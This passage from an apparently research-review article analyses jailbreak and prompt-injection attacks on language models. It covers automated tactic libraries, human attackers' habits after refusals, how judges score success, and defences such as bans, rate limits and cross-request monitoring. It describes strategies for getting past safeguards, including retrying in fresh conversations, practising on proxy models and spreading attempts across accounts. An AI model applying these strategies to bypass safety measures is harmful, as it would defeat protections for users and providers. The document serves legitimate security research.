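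Wang and colleagues also compared each of the four original methods with JailExpert restricted to that method's past successes. Both had much the same material, so the main difference was how the attacker used it. JailExpert gained about 6 points on average across the four methods and three targets, but individual results ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 42. Choosing tactics better apparently helps a lot when the original method uses them badly, but not much otherwise.

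How well the attacker model turns a tactic into a prompt may matter at least as much as either factor. STAR generates new tactics by mixing its own model's internal representations of known ones, then uses a second model to write the prompts. When the second model was trained with reinforcement learning, the average success rate across seven targets was 80%. Without training, it was 41%, or 49% when the model's instructions included a few worked examples.

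Using a greater variety of tactics made almost no difference to STAR's success. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of starting tactics from 20 to 100, the average distance between the generated tactics nearly tripled, but the success rate on Llama 2 7B rose only from 76% to 77%. The attack uses only five tactics per request, so having many more to choose from may not help much. The quality of the tactics still mattered. With the same trained writer, STAR's tactics averaged a 75% success rate and tactics from the small model Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 55%, although the writer had been trained only on STAR's tactics.

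The success rate also depends on which model writes the prompts. With the same frozen library of 21 tactics, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 39% of requests against Llama 3 8B when Llama 2 7B wrote the prompts, and on 57% when Llama 3 70B did.

Once a library contains few bad tactics, improving the tactics and their wording seems to matter more than improving how the attacker chooses among them. Choice mattered much more in Shukla and colleagues' bandit experiments, where many of the 70 tactics did worse than a plain request. DARWIN's admission test removes many such tactics in advance, so a bandit would have fewer to rule out during the attack.

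### When the target model changes

None of these papers tests a library before and after a provider updates the target. The nearest evidence comes from moving a library to a different model. Liu and colleagues built AutoDAN-Turbo's 21-tactic library by attacking Llama 2 7B, then used it on six other targets, first keeping the library frozen and then allowing it to update. They also tried seven attacker models.

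With the six new attacker models, updating the library raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points on average and never by more than 5. With the original attacker model, the system found no new tactics on any target, and the success rate hardly changed. Expanding the library therefore required an attacker model that produced different tactics, as well as a new target.

JailExpert's experience also transferred well between models. On Llama 2 13B, it succeeded on 91% of requests with experience from that model, 94% with experience from Llama 2 7B and 99% with experience from GPT-4 Turbo. But on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using experience from another model lowered its success rate by 7 points.

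These results probably make libraries look more durable than they are. Two models from the same period may share many weaknesses, but a provider who updates a model can train it against the tactics attackers have been using. DARWIN's guard model, for example, gets better at blocking earlier versions of the pool as it trains on new attacks. General rules should outlast stored prompts, just as tactics outlast exact wordings, but a rule won't help once the provider has fixed the weakness it relies on.

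An update can also make a library's records misleading, much like outdated results from a proxy model. Because a tactic succeeded many times in the past, JailExpert might keep trying it after it stops working. ASTRA has this problem too, and it might also avoid a tactic that an update has made effective because an older entry advises against it. An attacker could reduce both problems by retesting a few stored tactics whenever the success rate suddenly falls.

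## How human attackers choose and switch tactics

People who jailbreak models by hand mostly learn tactics from one another and rely on memory, whereas automated attacks build their libraries of tactics from detailed logs. Researchers have studied human attackers through interviews, an experiment, chat logs and competitions. Many of the competitions involve a related attack called prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make it do something its user didn't ask for.

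### Where the first tactic comes from

In the two months after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind it*, 2023). They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. Many interviewees took their first ideas from group chats and social media and then modified them. Even professional red-teamers, who had an academic framework for attacking older kinds of model, went to Twitter to build a new set of tools. All the interviewees said they meant no harm, so criminals may behave differently.

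Some communities also ranked tactics. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a website, active from early 2023 to 2024, where users voted jailbreaks up or down and the list ranked them by net votes. This resembles a bandit algorithm run by a crowd, since each user can try the current leader and report the result. But net votes depend on both how well a tactic works and how many people have tried it. If tactic A gets 300 votes up and 200 down, it ranks above tactic B with 60 up and none down, although A worked for 60% of voters and B for all of them. Users could change their votes when a jailbreak stopped working, but many presumably never came back to do so.

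Shared jailbreaks also take time to spread. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that they usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Some Discord groups asked members not to repost prompts publicly, to avoid detection. An attacker who copies a prompt from a public website may therefore get one that the provider has already patched against. *PrompTrend* (2025) tested attacks collected from online communities and found success rates of only 2.8% for Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub, though rewritten versions might do much better.

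How much people know about jailbreaks affects what they try first. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 46 self-rated novices and 46 self-rated experts tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a fake news story. They had unlimited attempts, each in a new conversation, and could stop whenever they liked. 39 of the novices began by just asking for the story, compared with 11 of the experts. All of these plain requests failed. Next, 21 novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and these failed too.

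An attacker who doesn't know the target might reasonably use the first message to ask plainly and find out whether a disguise is necessary, since the open models that Shukla and colleagues tested often fulfilled undisguised requests. The novices' small changes seem a worse use of messages because they left the harmful purpose obvious.

The experts mostly imitated known jailbreaks, often using the same keywords. The paper gives the number who did so as 41, or 95.3%, which would fit a group of 43 rather than 46. The experts were more likely than the novices to get a detailed answer, but the novices' ideas were more varied, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples to copy. Some novices came up with the idea of presenting the request as a way to protect people, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. In bandit terms, the experts exploited tactics that already worked,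 while the novices explored new ones. The success rates are only of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

Half of the participants could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this access made no statistically significant difference. One participant passed messages by hand between an assistant model and the target, using each of the target's replies to get a better prompt from the assistant. PAIR automates much the same procedure.

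### What people do after a refusal

The best data on how people retry prompts come from requests for fiction. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) studies 275,635 story requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-mini. The researchers linked requests with similar wording, even across separate conversations, to see how people revised them. Many of the requests were sexually explicit, and the models refused about 23% of those.

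After a model refused a sensitive request, users sent the same text again as their next linked prompt 17% of the time, compared with 8% after other replies. Resending avoided a refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. Among people who tried resending in both the same conversation and a new one, 28% of resends in a new conversation avoided a refusal, compared with 7% in the same one.

If every try were independent, three resends in new conversations would avoid a refusal at least once 63% of the time, compared with 20% in the same conversation. The real gain from resending is probably smaller, since models refuse some requests every time. But a single refusal seems to be weak evidence against a tactic, at least for borderline requests to these older models. JSB may therefore give up on some tactics too early, because it moves a thread to another approach after one flat refusal.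 The gap between new and continued conversations also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that attacks work better after dropping part of the earlier conversation.

Inie and colleagues' interviewees described the same habits. Some regenerated the reply until they got a better one, and some started a new conversation. One said that once a story has taken a wrong turn it can't be recovered, so the only remedy is to undo the messages that led there. Others stayed in the conversation and escalated, getting the model to agree to something small and then asking for slightly more each time.

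Deshmukh and colleagues also found that, among groups of linked prompts that contained a jailbreak, 83.1% had one in the very first prompt. This suggests that most people choose a jailbreak in advance instead of waiting for a refusal. The figure may be too high, because two prompts are linked only if they share much of their wording. If someone sends a short request, gets a refusal, and then puts the request inside a long jailbreak template, the two prompts may share too little text to be linked. The jailbreak would then appear to be the first prompt, even though it was a response to a refusal.

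Conversations from expert red-teamers could show when switching tactics helps, but only if they include failed attempts. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) comes with 537 conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, and all of them are successful jailbreaks. Suppose such a collection has 40 conversations in which the attacker kept to tactic A and 20 in which the attacker switched to B. If 50 people had kept to A and 200 had switched, keeping to A worked 80% of the time and switching worked 10%. If 400 had kept to A and 25 had switched, those rates would be reversed. The collection would be the same in both cases. Jailbreaks shared online have the same problem, because few people post their failures.

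### Persisting and giving up

Most of the recreational attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They had no fixed limit on the number of messages and no clear rule for stopping. They stopped when the output seemed good enough for their purpose.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed logs that include failed attempts. The logs cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025 on Crucible, a training site with 30 language-model challenges. Most of the challenges involved extracting a secret or injecting instructions, and a program checked whether the user had succeeded. Only 2% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 49% of the challenges they tried. The 2% figure is a poor guide to a typical user's chances because a single very hard challenge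 received about a quarter of all attempts and one user made 37,698 attempts.

The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% of users never solved a challenge. People who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, while those who didn't spent 42 minutes before giving up. (Another passage gives a median of 1.5 minutes for solving a challenge by hand, presumably measured differently.) It's hard to say whether the people who gave up should have stopped sooner or tried something different, since they may have been less skilled or facing harder challenges.

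Users who automated at least part of their attack solved 69.5% of challenges, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Mulla and colleagues point out that people are more likely to automate when a challenge is hard, so the groups aren't directly comparable. The "automated" label also partly reflects persistence, because any session with more than 1,000 messages counted as automated, and the number of messages was the strongest signal in the classifier that labelled less obvious sessions. Some of the advantage may therefore come simply from making more attempts. In one automated session, the attack succeeded on attempt 614.

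*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 and gives some information about people who decline to try a challenge. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 solved at least one of the 11 challenges. Of those 217, 98% solved the first challenge and 34% solved the last. Another 96 of them started the last challenge without solving it, and 47 never started it.

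All 47 players who did not try the last challenge had solved fewer than ten. Another 46 players with fewer than ten solves did try it, and only one succeeded, so skipping it may have been sensible. But this result makes weaker players' chances look worse than they were, because solving the last challenge counted toward a player's total and could bring it to ten. The logs record when players started and solved challenges but not what they typed, so they don't show which tactics players used.

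Experts can work fast. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven specialists spent 144 hours on prompt injection and submitted 2,894 attacks, or one every three minutes. Of these, 386 worked against at least one target model, or one every 22 minutes, and each success cost about $50.

### A competition in which people defeated every challenge

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants defeated every challenge, including those protected by published defences. Most individual submissions failed, and for many combinations of model and defence, fewer than one in ten worked.

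The result is only limited evidence about jailbreaks, because all of the challenges were prompt injections against agents. Participants had to get an agent to take an unwanted action, such as sending an email, that would have been harmless if the user had asked for it. In a jailbreak, the model should refuse the request itself. The study also tested two jailbreak defences, but only with automated attacks. The competition does show that a large and motivated group can find weaknesses that the defenders' own tests missed, and there is no obvious reason why jailbreaks would be different.

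Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which gave them more feedback than an attacker usually gets from a chatbot's replies. But nobody told them which defences were in place. They also had a reason to keep refining an attack after it worked, unlike an attacker who only wants an answer and would stop at the first success. Shorter attacks earned more points, and each challenge had a 200-dollar prize for the shortest one.

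Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 of the scenarios, allowing the search up to 800 messages for each. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares a single run of the search with the combined efforts of up to several hundred people, and the search's results varied a lot from run to run. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

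The comparison is also out of date. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained through self-play that substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of prompt injections from 2025. According to the paper, this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general. The human attacks came from an existing dataset, while GPT-Red wrote new ones, so the test favoured GPT-Red if people had originally written their attacks for other models.

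### Where people and algorithms differ

People transfer tactics between models much as MAJIC does with its proxy. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants could switch freely between anonymous models and adapt what had worked on one to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks people found on one model often worked on others, especially attacks found on certain models, including OpenAI's o3. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues built a different kind of proxy by writing his own hidden instructions for a model and then attacking it, so that he could tell exactly when an attack had got past them.

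People seem to be worse than algorithms at keeping track of results. Most of the interviewees had no structured record of their prompts or the outputs, and several thought they should have one. When a tactic fails nine times out of ten, a bandit algorithm records all ten results, but a person may mainly remember the one impressive success. But one interviewee scored models in a spreadsheet, and another described a grid of attack types and sensitive topics, which would make it easy to see which combinations nobody had tried.

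In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the share of attempts that worked stayed roughly constant for every model during the competition, though it should have risen if people quickly learned which tactics worked. This is only weak evidence against learning, because good players may have moved on to harder scenarios while beginners kept arriving. A few skilled people also had a disproportionate effect on the results, so the average is a poor guide to how the best attackers behave.

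The clearest advantage people have over a simple bandit or Markov chain is that they can ask why an attempt failed. One interviewee described tracing each problem in the output back to the part of the prompt that caused it. Another asked the model to compare its answer with what he had wanted and to suggest what he should have asked for. On Crucible, people working by hand often paused between messages, which Mulla and colleagues interpret as time spent analysing the reply. A bandit or MAJIC's matrix reduces the same reply to a success or a failure. If a target refuses tactic A because of one conspicuous word, a person might notice the word, change it and keep A, while the algorithm would only lower its estimate of A.

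ASTRA and DARWIN have a language model analyse failures, so this kind of diagnosis is no longer unique to people. It is also unclear how often people's diagnoses are right. The interviewees talked about intuition and snap judgements, and some compared the activity to alchemy, in which you mix things together without knowing why they work. None of these studies checked a person's explanation for a refusal against its actual cause.

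## How success is measured and how far results can be compared

On Crucible, a program could check whether an attacker had extracted a secret. Most jailbreak studies need a judge to decide whether a reply is harmful enough to count as a success, and judges often disagree about the same reply. Papers also differ in how many messages they allow, how they count failures and which requests they use. These differences can affect reported success rates as much as the choice of attack does.

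### Nine judges, one set of replies

To find out how much the choice of judge matters, Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh used nine automated judges to rescore replies that TRAP and four other attacks had obtained from DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B on 30 requests. TRAP ranked first under its own judge, but no attack ranked first under all nine.

Three people also labelled a shared set of replies without seeing the automated verdicts, and their majority vote became the reference label. The published percentages fit a set of 120 replies, 55 of which the majority counted as jailbreaks. The percentages also imply how many replies each judge accepted.

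| Judge | Accepted, of 55 real successes | Accepted, of 65 failures | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 3 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench's classifier | 48 | 2 | 0.92 |
| PAIR's judge | 38 | 3 | 0.82 |
| TAP's judge | 34 | 1 | 0.80 |
| FlipAttack's judge | 27 | 1 | 0.74 |
| TRAP's judge | 32 | 7 | 0.74 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54 | 34 | 0.73 |
| List of refusal phrases | 52 | 43 | 0.64 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of real successes that a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 0.5. The ninth judge, Claude Opus 5, declined to classify many of the replies and has no accuracy figure.

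Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. TRAP's judge missed 23 of the 55 real successes, while Llama Guard missed only one but labelled more than half of the failures as successes. On similar replies, an attack that never worked would have a success rate of about 52% if Llama Guard were the judge.

The study summarises the disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

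where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Across the automated judges and the human labels, alpha was 0.41, so they disagreed 59% as often as they would have by chance. Claude's refusals may have lowered this figure if they counted as rejections.

Some of the disagreement is noise. PAIR's judge and TAP's judge use the same model, instructions and inputs, yet one accepted 41 of the 120 replies and the other accepted 35. In one example, the same reply got a 10 from PAIR's judge and a 1 from TAP's.

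A judge can also be biased against a particular attack. FlipAttack, one of the baselines, obfuscates the text of the request. TRAP's judge lowers the score if it finds this kind of obfuscation in the attack prompt, even when the reply is readable and detailed. In one example, it gave a FlipAttack reply a failing score of 4, while seven of the other eight judges accepted it. FlipAttack's success rates of 0% to 1% in the main comparison with TRAP may therefore be due as much to the judge as to the attack.

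The more attempts a method makes, the more likely the judge is to wrongly count a failed one as a success. With the 3% error rate from the earlier example, the chance of at least one false success rises from 14% over five failed attempts to about 70% over 40. The real chance is probably much lower, because many failed replies are plain refusals that most judges reject easily. Even so, a method that makes 40 attempts per request needs a stricter judge than a method that makes one.

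### Successes of different value

A success rate also counts a barely adequate reply the same as a complete one. MAJIC has a 95.7% success rate against GPT-4o but a harmfulness score of only 0.55. Qi and colleagues used different judges for the two figures, HarmBench's classifier for the success rate and GPT-4 for the harmfulness score.

If failed requests score about 0, MAJIC's successes have an average harmfulness of 0.57 (0.55/0.957). The same calculation gives 0.47 for AutoDAN-Turbo and 0.31 for both PAIR and TAP. MAJIC's success rate is about three times PAIR's, but its harmfulness score is more than five times PAIR's. The success rate here understates MAJIC's advantage over PAIR, although it overstates how dangerous the attack is in absolute terms.

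How much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak also depends on the target model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how much worse Claude models did on benchmarks when jailbroken. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. At the same success rate, an attacker would therefore get considerably more usable help from Opus.

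### How caps distort query counts

The average query count can mislead even if every verdict is right. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 40% of requests, after 10 messages on average, and never succeeds on the rest. With a cap of 40 messages, the average is

$$0.4\times10+0.6\times40=28.$$

With a cap of 80, it is 52, although the attacker succeeds on the same requests after the same number of messages.

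Qi and colleagues' results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have this problem. The baselines' failures apparently counted as 80 messages each, but MAJIC's can't have. MAJIC averaged 29.5 messages and succeeded on 41.2% of requests. Even if every success had taken only one message, its failures could have counted for at most

$$\frac{29.5-0.412\times1}{0.588}\approx49.5$$

messages each. A cap of 40, as in MAJIC's runs on GPT-4o, would fit these figures, with successes taking 14.5 messages on average.

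If MAJIC's failures had counted as 80 instead of 40, its average on Claude would have been about 53. That is still better than the baselines' 77 to 80, but the gap is roughly half as large. On GPT-4o, where MAJIC rarely failed, the same correction only raises its average from 13.1 to 14.8, compared with 25.7 for AutoDAN-Turbo. Unequal caps therefore distort the results most on the hardest targets. They don't explain MAJIC's higher success rates, because a larger cap can only help the baselines succeed.

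Averaging over successes alone has a different problem, because it rewards giving up early. Suppose an attack succeeds on three requests with the first message and on two more with the fortieth. Its average is 1 message if it is capped at 10 messages per request, and 16.6 if it is capped at 40. The attack looks much less efficient with the higher cap, even though it succeeds on the same three requests just as quickly and on two more.

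Papers could avoid both problems by reporting the success rate at every budget. If failures count as the full cap $B$, the average query count follows directly from those rates:

$$\mathrm{AQC}(B)=\sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\bigl(1-\mathrm{ASR}(b)\bigr),\qquad \mathrm{ASR}(0)=0.$$

This works because the attacker sends message $b+1$ only if the first $b$ messages have failed. Readers could then compare any two methods at the same cap.

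Comparisons also depend on which messages are counted. Shukla and colleagues allow one message per test request, but their algorithm first sends 9,036 exploration messages. If the attacker explores on the target itself and has only the 1,239 test requests to attack, exploration adds about seven messages per request. For an attacker with many more requests, it would add fewer messages per request.

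### Would trying again have worked as well?

MAJIC's success rate against GPT-4o rises from 12.25% with one message to 95.75% with forty. Qi and colleagues cite this increase as evidence that MAJIC adapts effectively, but sending more messages also raises the success rate of an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts.

If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

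$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.1225$ and $n=40$, this is 99.5%, compared with MAJIC's 95.75%. The attacker would also need 8.1 messages on average, compared with MAJIC's 13.1. Taken literally, these numbers would mean MAJIC does worse than repeating its own opening move.

The formula assumes that all requests are equally difficult, so it overstates how much retrying helps. Extra tries add little on easy requests, which succeed within a few tries, and nothing on requests that never succeed. The table shows three sets of requests with the same first-try success rate, all for an attacker that doesn't learn from earlier tries.

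| Chance of success per try | Success rate after 40 tries (%) | Average messages |
|---|---|---|
| 12.25% on every request | 99.5 | 8.1 |
| 20% on half, 4.5% on the other half | 92.1 | 11.8 |
| 24.5% on half, 0% on the other half | 50.0 | 22.0 |

MAJIC's results are quite close to the second row, so an attacker could get similar numbers without learning if the requests varied moderately in difficulty. If the requests were more like those in the third row, they would show a very large benefit from adapting. We can't tell which is the case from the success rates at one and forty messages.

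The shape of the curve contains a little more information. The share of still-unsolved requests that succeed with message $b$ is

$$h_b=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}(b)-\mathrm{ASR}(b-1)}{1-\mathrm{ASR}(b-1)}.$$

If an attacker repeats the same kind of attempt, $h_b$ stays constant when the requests are equally difficult and falls when they are not, because the easy ones drop out first. If $h_b$ rises, later attempts must be better than earlier ones. MAJIC's first message worked on 12.25% of requests, and each later message worked on about 7.5% of the remaining ones on average. This drop isn't evidence of learning, but it doesn't rule learning out, since the remaining requests were probably harder.

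A random-choice control tests much more directly whether the attacker's method of choosing tactics improves its success rate. The control uses the same requests, tactics, attacker model, judge and cap, but picks each tactic at random and doesn't learn from the results. Difficult requests then lower the success rates of both versions equally.

MAJIC's random-order version, which reached 65.2%, is a partial control of this kind. It suggests that MAJIC's choices help, but it added each new tactic to the previous disguise, so it doesn't show how well 40 fresh attempts would have worked. A stricter control would start afresh each time and draw the tactic from MAJIC's initial probabilities. This would keep what MAJIC learned from the proxy model and remove only what it learned from the target.

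### A large study of three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) illustrates how much the details of a test matter. The study tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, with an uncensored open model as the attacker. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed that the reply was harmful. The table gives success rates in percent.

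| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| PAIR (incomplete runs) | 7.66 | 4.70 | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17 | 0.04 | Not run |

The last row uses a different denominator. Franco tried six fixed disguises on every request and counted each one as a separate attempt, making 46,956 attempts per model. A TAP attempt covers a whole search with many messages. If the 80 successes with fixed disguises on Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, the success rate per request would be 1.0%, and the gap with TAP would be about 8 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. Franco's conclusion that fixed disguises rarely work still holds.

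Franco attributes most of the remaining weakness to adaptive attacks, but about half of TAP's successes may not have depended on feedback from the target. Under TAP, 247 of 477 successes on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1 came at the first of three steps. In standard TAP, the attacker model writes the first prompts before it has seen any reply, and Franco's version may work the same way. The main results list different totals, 393 and 685 successes. The total of 477 probably comes from an earlier panel of judges that Franco has since replaced.

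Feedback may contribute less to success in the later steps than it seems to, because those steps include more attempts. With Franco's settings, standard TAP would send at most 3 messages in the first step and 21 in the next two combined. Without a control that sends 24 unrelated prompts, it's hard to tell how much the search itself adds.

The study also describes the persuasive rewrite as the strongest attack on Fable 5.1, but it reports more successes for TAP, 685 to 597. The rewrite still came close to TAP's tree search, even though it uses a single message and has no feedback to adapt to.

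The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is less reliable because Franco tested Fable 5.1 later, with a newer attacker model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar amounts, but the persuasive rewrite's rate rose far more than TAP's. A stronger attacker might help the rewrite more, though, because the rewrite depends entirely on how well the attacker model writes one message, while TAP can recover from a poor start.

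The model that scored replies during TAP's search changed too. Only replies that this scorer flagged went to the five judges, who upheld 59.9% of them on Fable 5 and 93.8% on Fable 5.1. That implies the scorer flagged about 656 replies on Fable 5 (8.4% of requests) and 730 on Fable 5.1 (9.3%), a much smaller gap than the one between the final success rates. If TAP stopped whenever the scorer flagged a success, about 260 searches on Fable 5 ended on a reply that the judges later rejected, and some of them might have found a real success if they had continued.

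Success rates also depend on whether empty replies are counted. Fable 5 returned nothing on 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Without these attempts, TAP's success rate is 9.7% against Fable 5, 12.1% against Fable 5.1 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco infers that Fable 5's apparent resistance to tree search comes largely from declining to answer. That may explain how the model resists, but an empty reply is still a failure for the attacker, so the original rates are the better measure of risk. Leaving out empty replies also makes the comparison less equal, because if a model declines the most obviously harmful prompts, the ones it answers will tend to be better disguised.

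The threshold for agreement among the judges matters even more. The rates below combine TAP and the persuasive rewrite, in percent.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All 5 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

The success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 is more than seven times higher under the most lenient rule than under the strictest. Opus 4.8 is the least robust of the three models if one or two votes are enough to count an attack as successful, while Fable 5.1 is the least robust if three or more are needed. Fable 5 is the most robust under every rule, although that result may still depend on the attacker model and the scorer.

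### Opposite results on GPT-OSS

In Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh's tests, neither TRAP nor any of the four methods they compared it with ever succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. Shukla and colleagues report that bandit algorithms beat the strongest general tactics by around 40 percentage points on the GPT-OSS models. The two studies' experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | TRAP | Bandit algorithms |
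|---|---|---|
| Results | 120B: 0 of 520 requests | 20B: 49% with Thompson sampling; 120B: 9% on average across all tactics |
| Requests | AdvBench | A new benchmark, including many technical requests |
| Tactics | 164 | 70 |
| Messages | Up to 10 per request | 1 per test request, after exploration |
| Judge | GPT-4o mini with extra checks, 7 out of 10 to pass | Gemma 3 27B, yes or no |
| Access to the target | Through a hosting service | On the researchers' own servers |

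The conflict is somewhat smaller than it seems, because the 49% comes from the 20-billion-parameter model and TRAP attacked only the larger one. The larger model was also the most resistant of Shukla and colleagues' 15 targets. Some of the 9% average on the larger model could be judging errors, since their judge was wrong on about 5% of a validation set.

TRAP probably didn't fail for lack of exploration. No attack succeeded, so none could stop early, and TRAP must have used its full allowance of 5,200 messages, an average of about 32 per tactic.

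A strict judge doesn't easily explain the GPT-OSS result either. TRAP's judge missed 42% of the real successes in the human-labelled set. If it had missed successes on GPT-OSS independently and at the same rate, the chance of it missing ten out of ten would be about 0.02%. It could still have missed many if it consistently misjudged the way GPT-OSS writes. The rescoring with nine judges covered only DeepSeek and Mistral, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

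The requests are a more plausible explanation. Many of Shukla and colleagues' requests succeed without any tactic, especially the technically phrased ones, which the 15 models fulfilled half the time on average. On the smaller GPT-OSS model, the bandit may have succeeded partly by avoiding tactics that make a request less likely to succeed.

TrailBlazer succeeded on 85.3% of AdvBench requests against GPT-OSS-20B under one judge and 21.8% under a stricter one, so the choice of requests can't fully explain the differences in results for the GPT-OSS family.

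The hosting service might also have used different settings or added its own filters. The conflict most likely comes from a combination of the larger model's resistance, AdvBench's more openly harmful requests and the difference in judges. An easy first test would be to rescore each paper's saved replies with the other paper's judge. If the results still conflicted, the next step would be to run both methods on the same requests and the same copy of the model.

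### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Equal conditions can change a ranking considerably, as when Crescendo rose from last place to second in *MT-JailBench* under a smaller budget and stricter judging. To compare ways of choosing tactics, researchers need to hold these things fixed:

- the requests, and any practice requests used beforehand
- the available tactics and the attacker model that words them
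- the target's exact version, settings and filters
- the message cap, and the rule for counting failures
- the judge that guides and stops the attack
- the judge that decides the final result

The judge that gives feedback during the attack should be different from the judge that scores the final results. Using the same feedback judge for every method gives them all equally good feedback, while a separate final judge makes it harder for a method to win by exploiting the feedback judge's mistakes. Researchers should also check the final judge against human labels on replies from the same targets and attacks, because a judge that works well on plain refusals may do badly on partial answers.

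The material a method starts with is harder to equalise. TRAP begins with a stock of successful prompts, while other methods begin with a proxy model or nothing. Researchers can give every method the same material or report how much of the result comes from it. On one target, GPT-4o mini, retrieval from a fixed stock raised TRAP's success rate with the full set of tactics from 23.1% to 61.5%, a gain that has little to do with how TRAP chooses tactics.

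Methods that learn across requests also need to be tested over several complete runs. An early success can change the choice of tactic on hundreds of later requests, so 520 requests in one run are not independent tests. TRAP processed its requests in a fixed order, which makes the experiment easier to repeat but doesn't show how much the order matters. Each new run should start with the requests shuffled and everything the method has learned erased.

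For methods that start afresh on each request, comparing results request by request is more precise than comparing overall success rates. Suppose two methods attack the same 400 requests and each succeeds on about 80%. If only the first method succeeds on 30 requests and only the second succeeds on another 15, their success rates differ by 3.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the same difference would look much more like chance.

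Saving individual verdicts also makes later comparisons easier. Franco kept every judge's vote, which made it possible to recalculate the results under each threshold without sending the target models another message.

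## Defences aimed at attackers who learn

An attacker who learns from the target needs enough attempts, replies that contain useful information, and a target that stays the same long enough for old results to remain valid. Defenders can try to deny the attacker each of these.

### Bans and rate limits

Suppose each try has a 5% chance of success and the provider bans an account after five refusals. With one account, the attacker's chance of success is

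$$1-0.95^5=22.6\%.$$

Without the ban, an attacker who sent 90 messages, the most that PAIR allows, would succeed 99% of the time.

A second account gives the attacker five more tries and raises the chance of success to $1-0.95^{10}=40.1\%$. Ten accounts raise it to 92.3%. On average, the attacker uses 4.4 accounts per success (1/0.226), so the value of a ban depends heavily on how hard it is to open a new account.

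These figures assume that all requests are equally difficult, which makes extra accounts look more useful than they are. In Tan and colleagues' tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB succeeded on 14% of requests with five messages and 31% with forty. If every message had the same chance of success, the rate after forty would have been 70%. However, an attacker can use what they learned on the first account to choose better tactics on the second.

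Bans make it especially hard to learn on the target itself. The exploration phase in Shukla and colleagues' bandit experiments took 9,036 messages. If a hosted target refused half of them and banned each account after five refusals, the attacker would need about 900 accounts. Yoon and colleagues gave up training TrailBlazer against hosted models after receiving account restriction alerts.

Bans hinder attackers much less if they have already learned on a proxy model. If an attacker finds a tactic there that works 20% of the time on the target, five independent tries have a 67% chance of at least one success. Strict bans therefore give attackers a stronger reason to practise on a proxy first.

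Rate limits slow attackers but don't necessarily stop them. At ten messages an hour, a full PAIR run takes nine hours, and 9,036 exploration messages take 38 days. The delay gives the provider time to notice the attack or change the model. *AIRTBench* (2025), which tests language models as autonomous red-teamers on Crucible's challenges, found that rate limits significantly affected the models' performance.

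Both measures can also affect honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, an honest user reaches five refusals after 250 messages on average. A provider would therefore have to count refusals over a short period, or count only the serious ones.

### Monitoring across requests

A rule that counts refusals per account misses an attacker who uses many accounts. It also misses harmful messages that the filter failed to block. Monitoring across requests addresses both problems by looking for signs of an attack in groups of messages.

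Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a system that works like this:

1. A classifier judges each message by itself.
2. The system also places the message in a group with earlier messages of similar meaning, whoever sent them.
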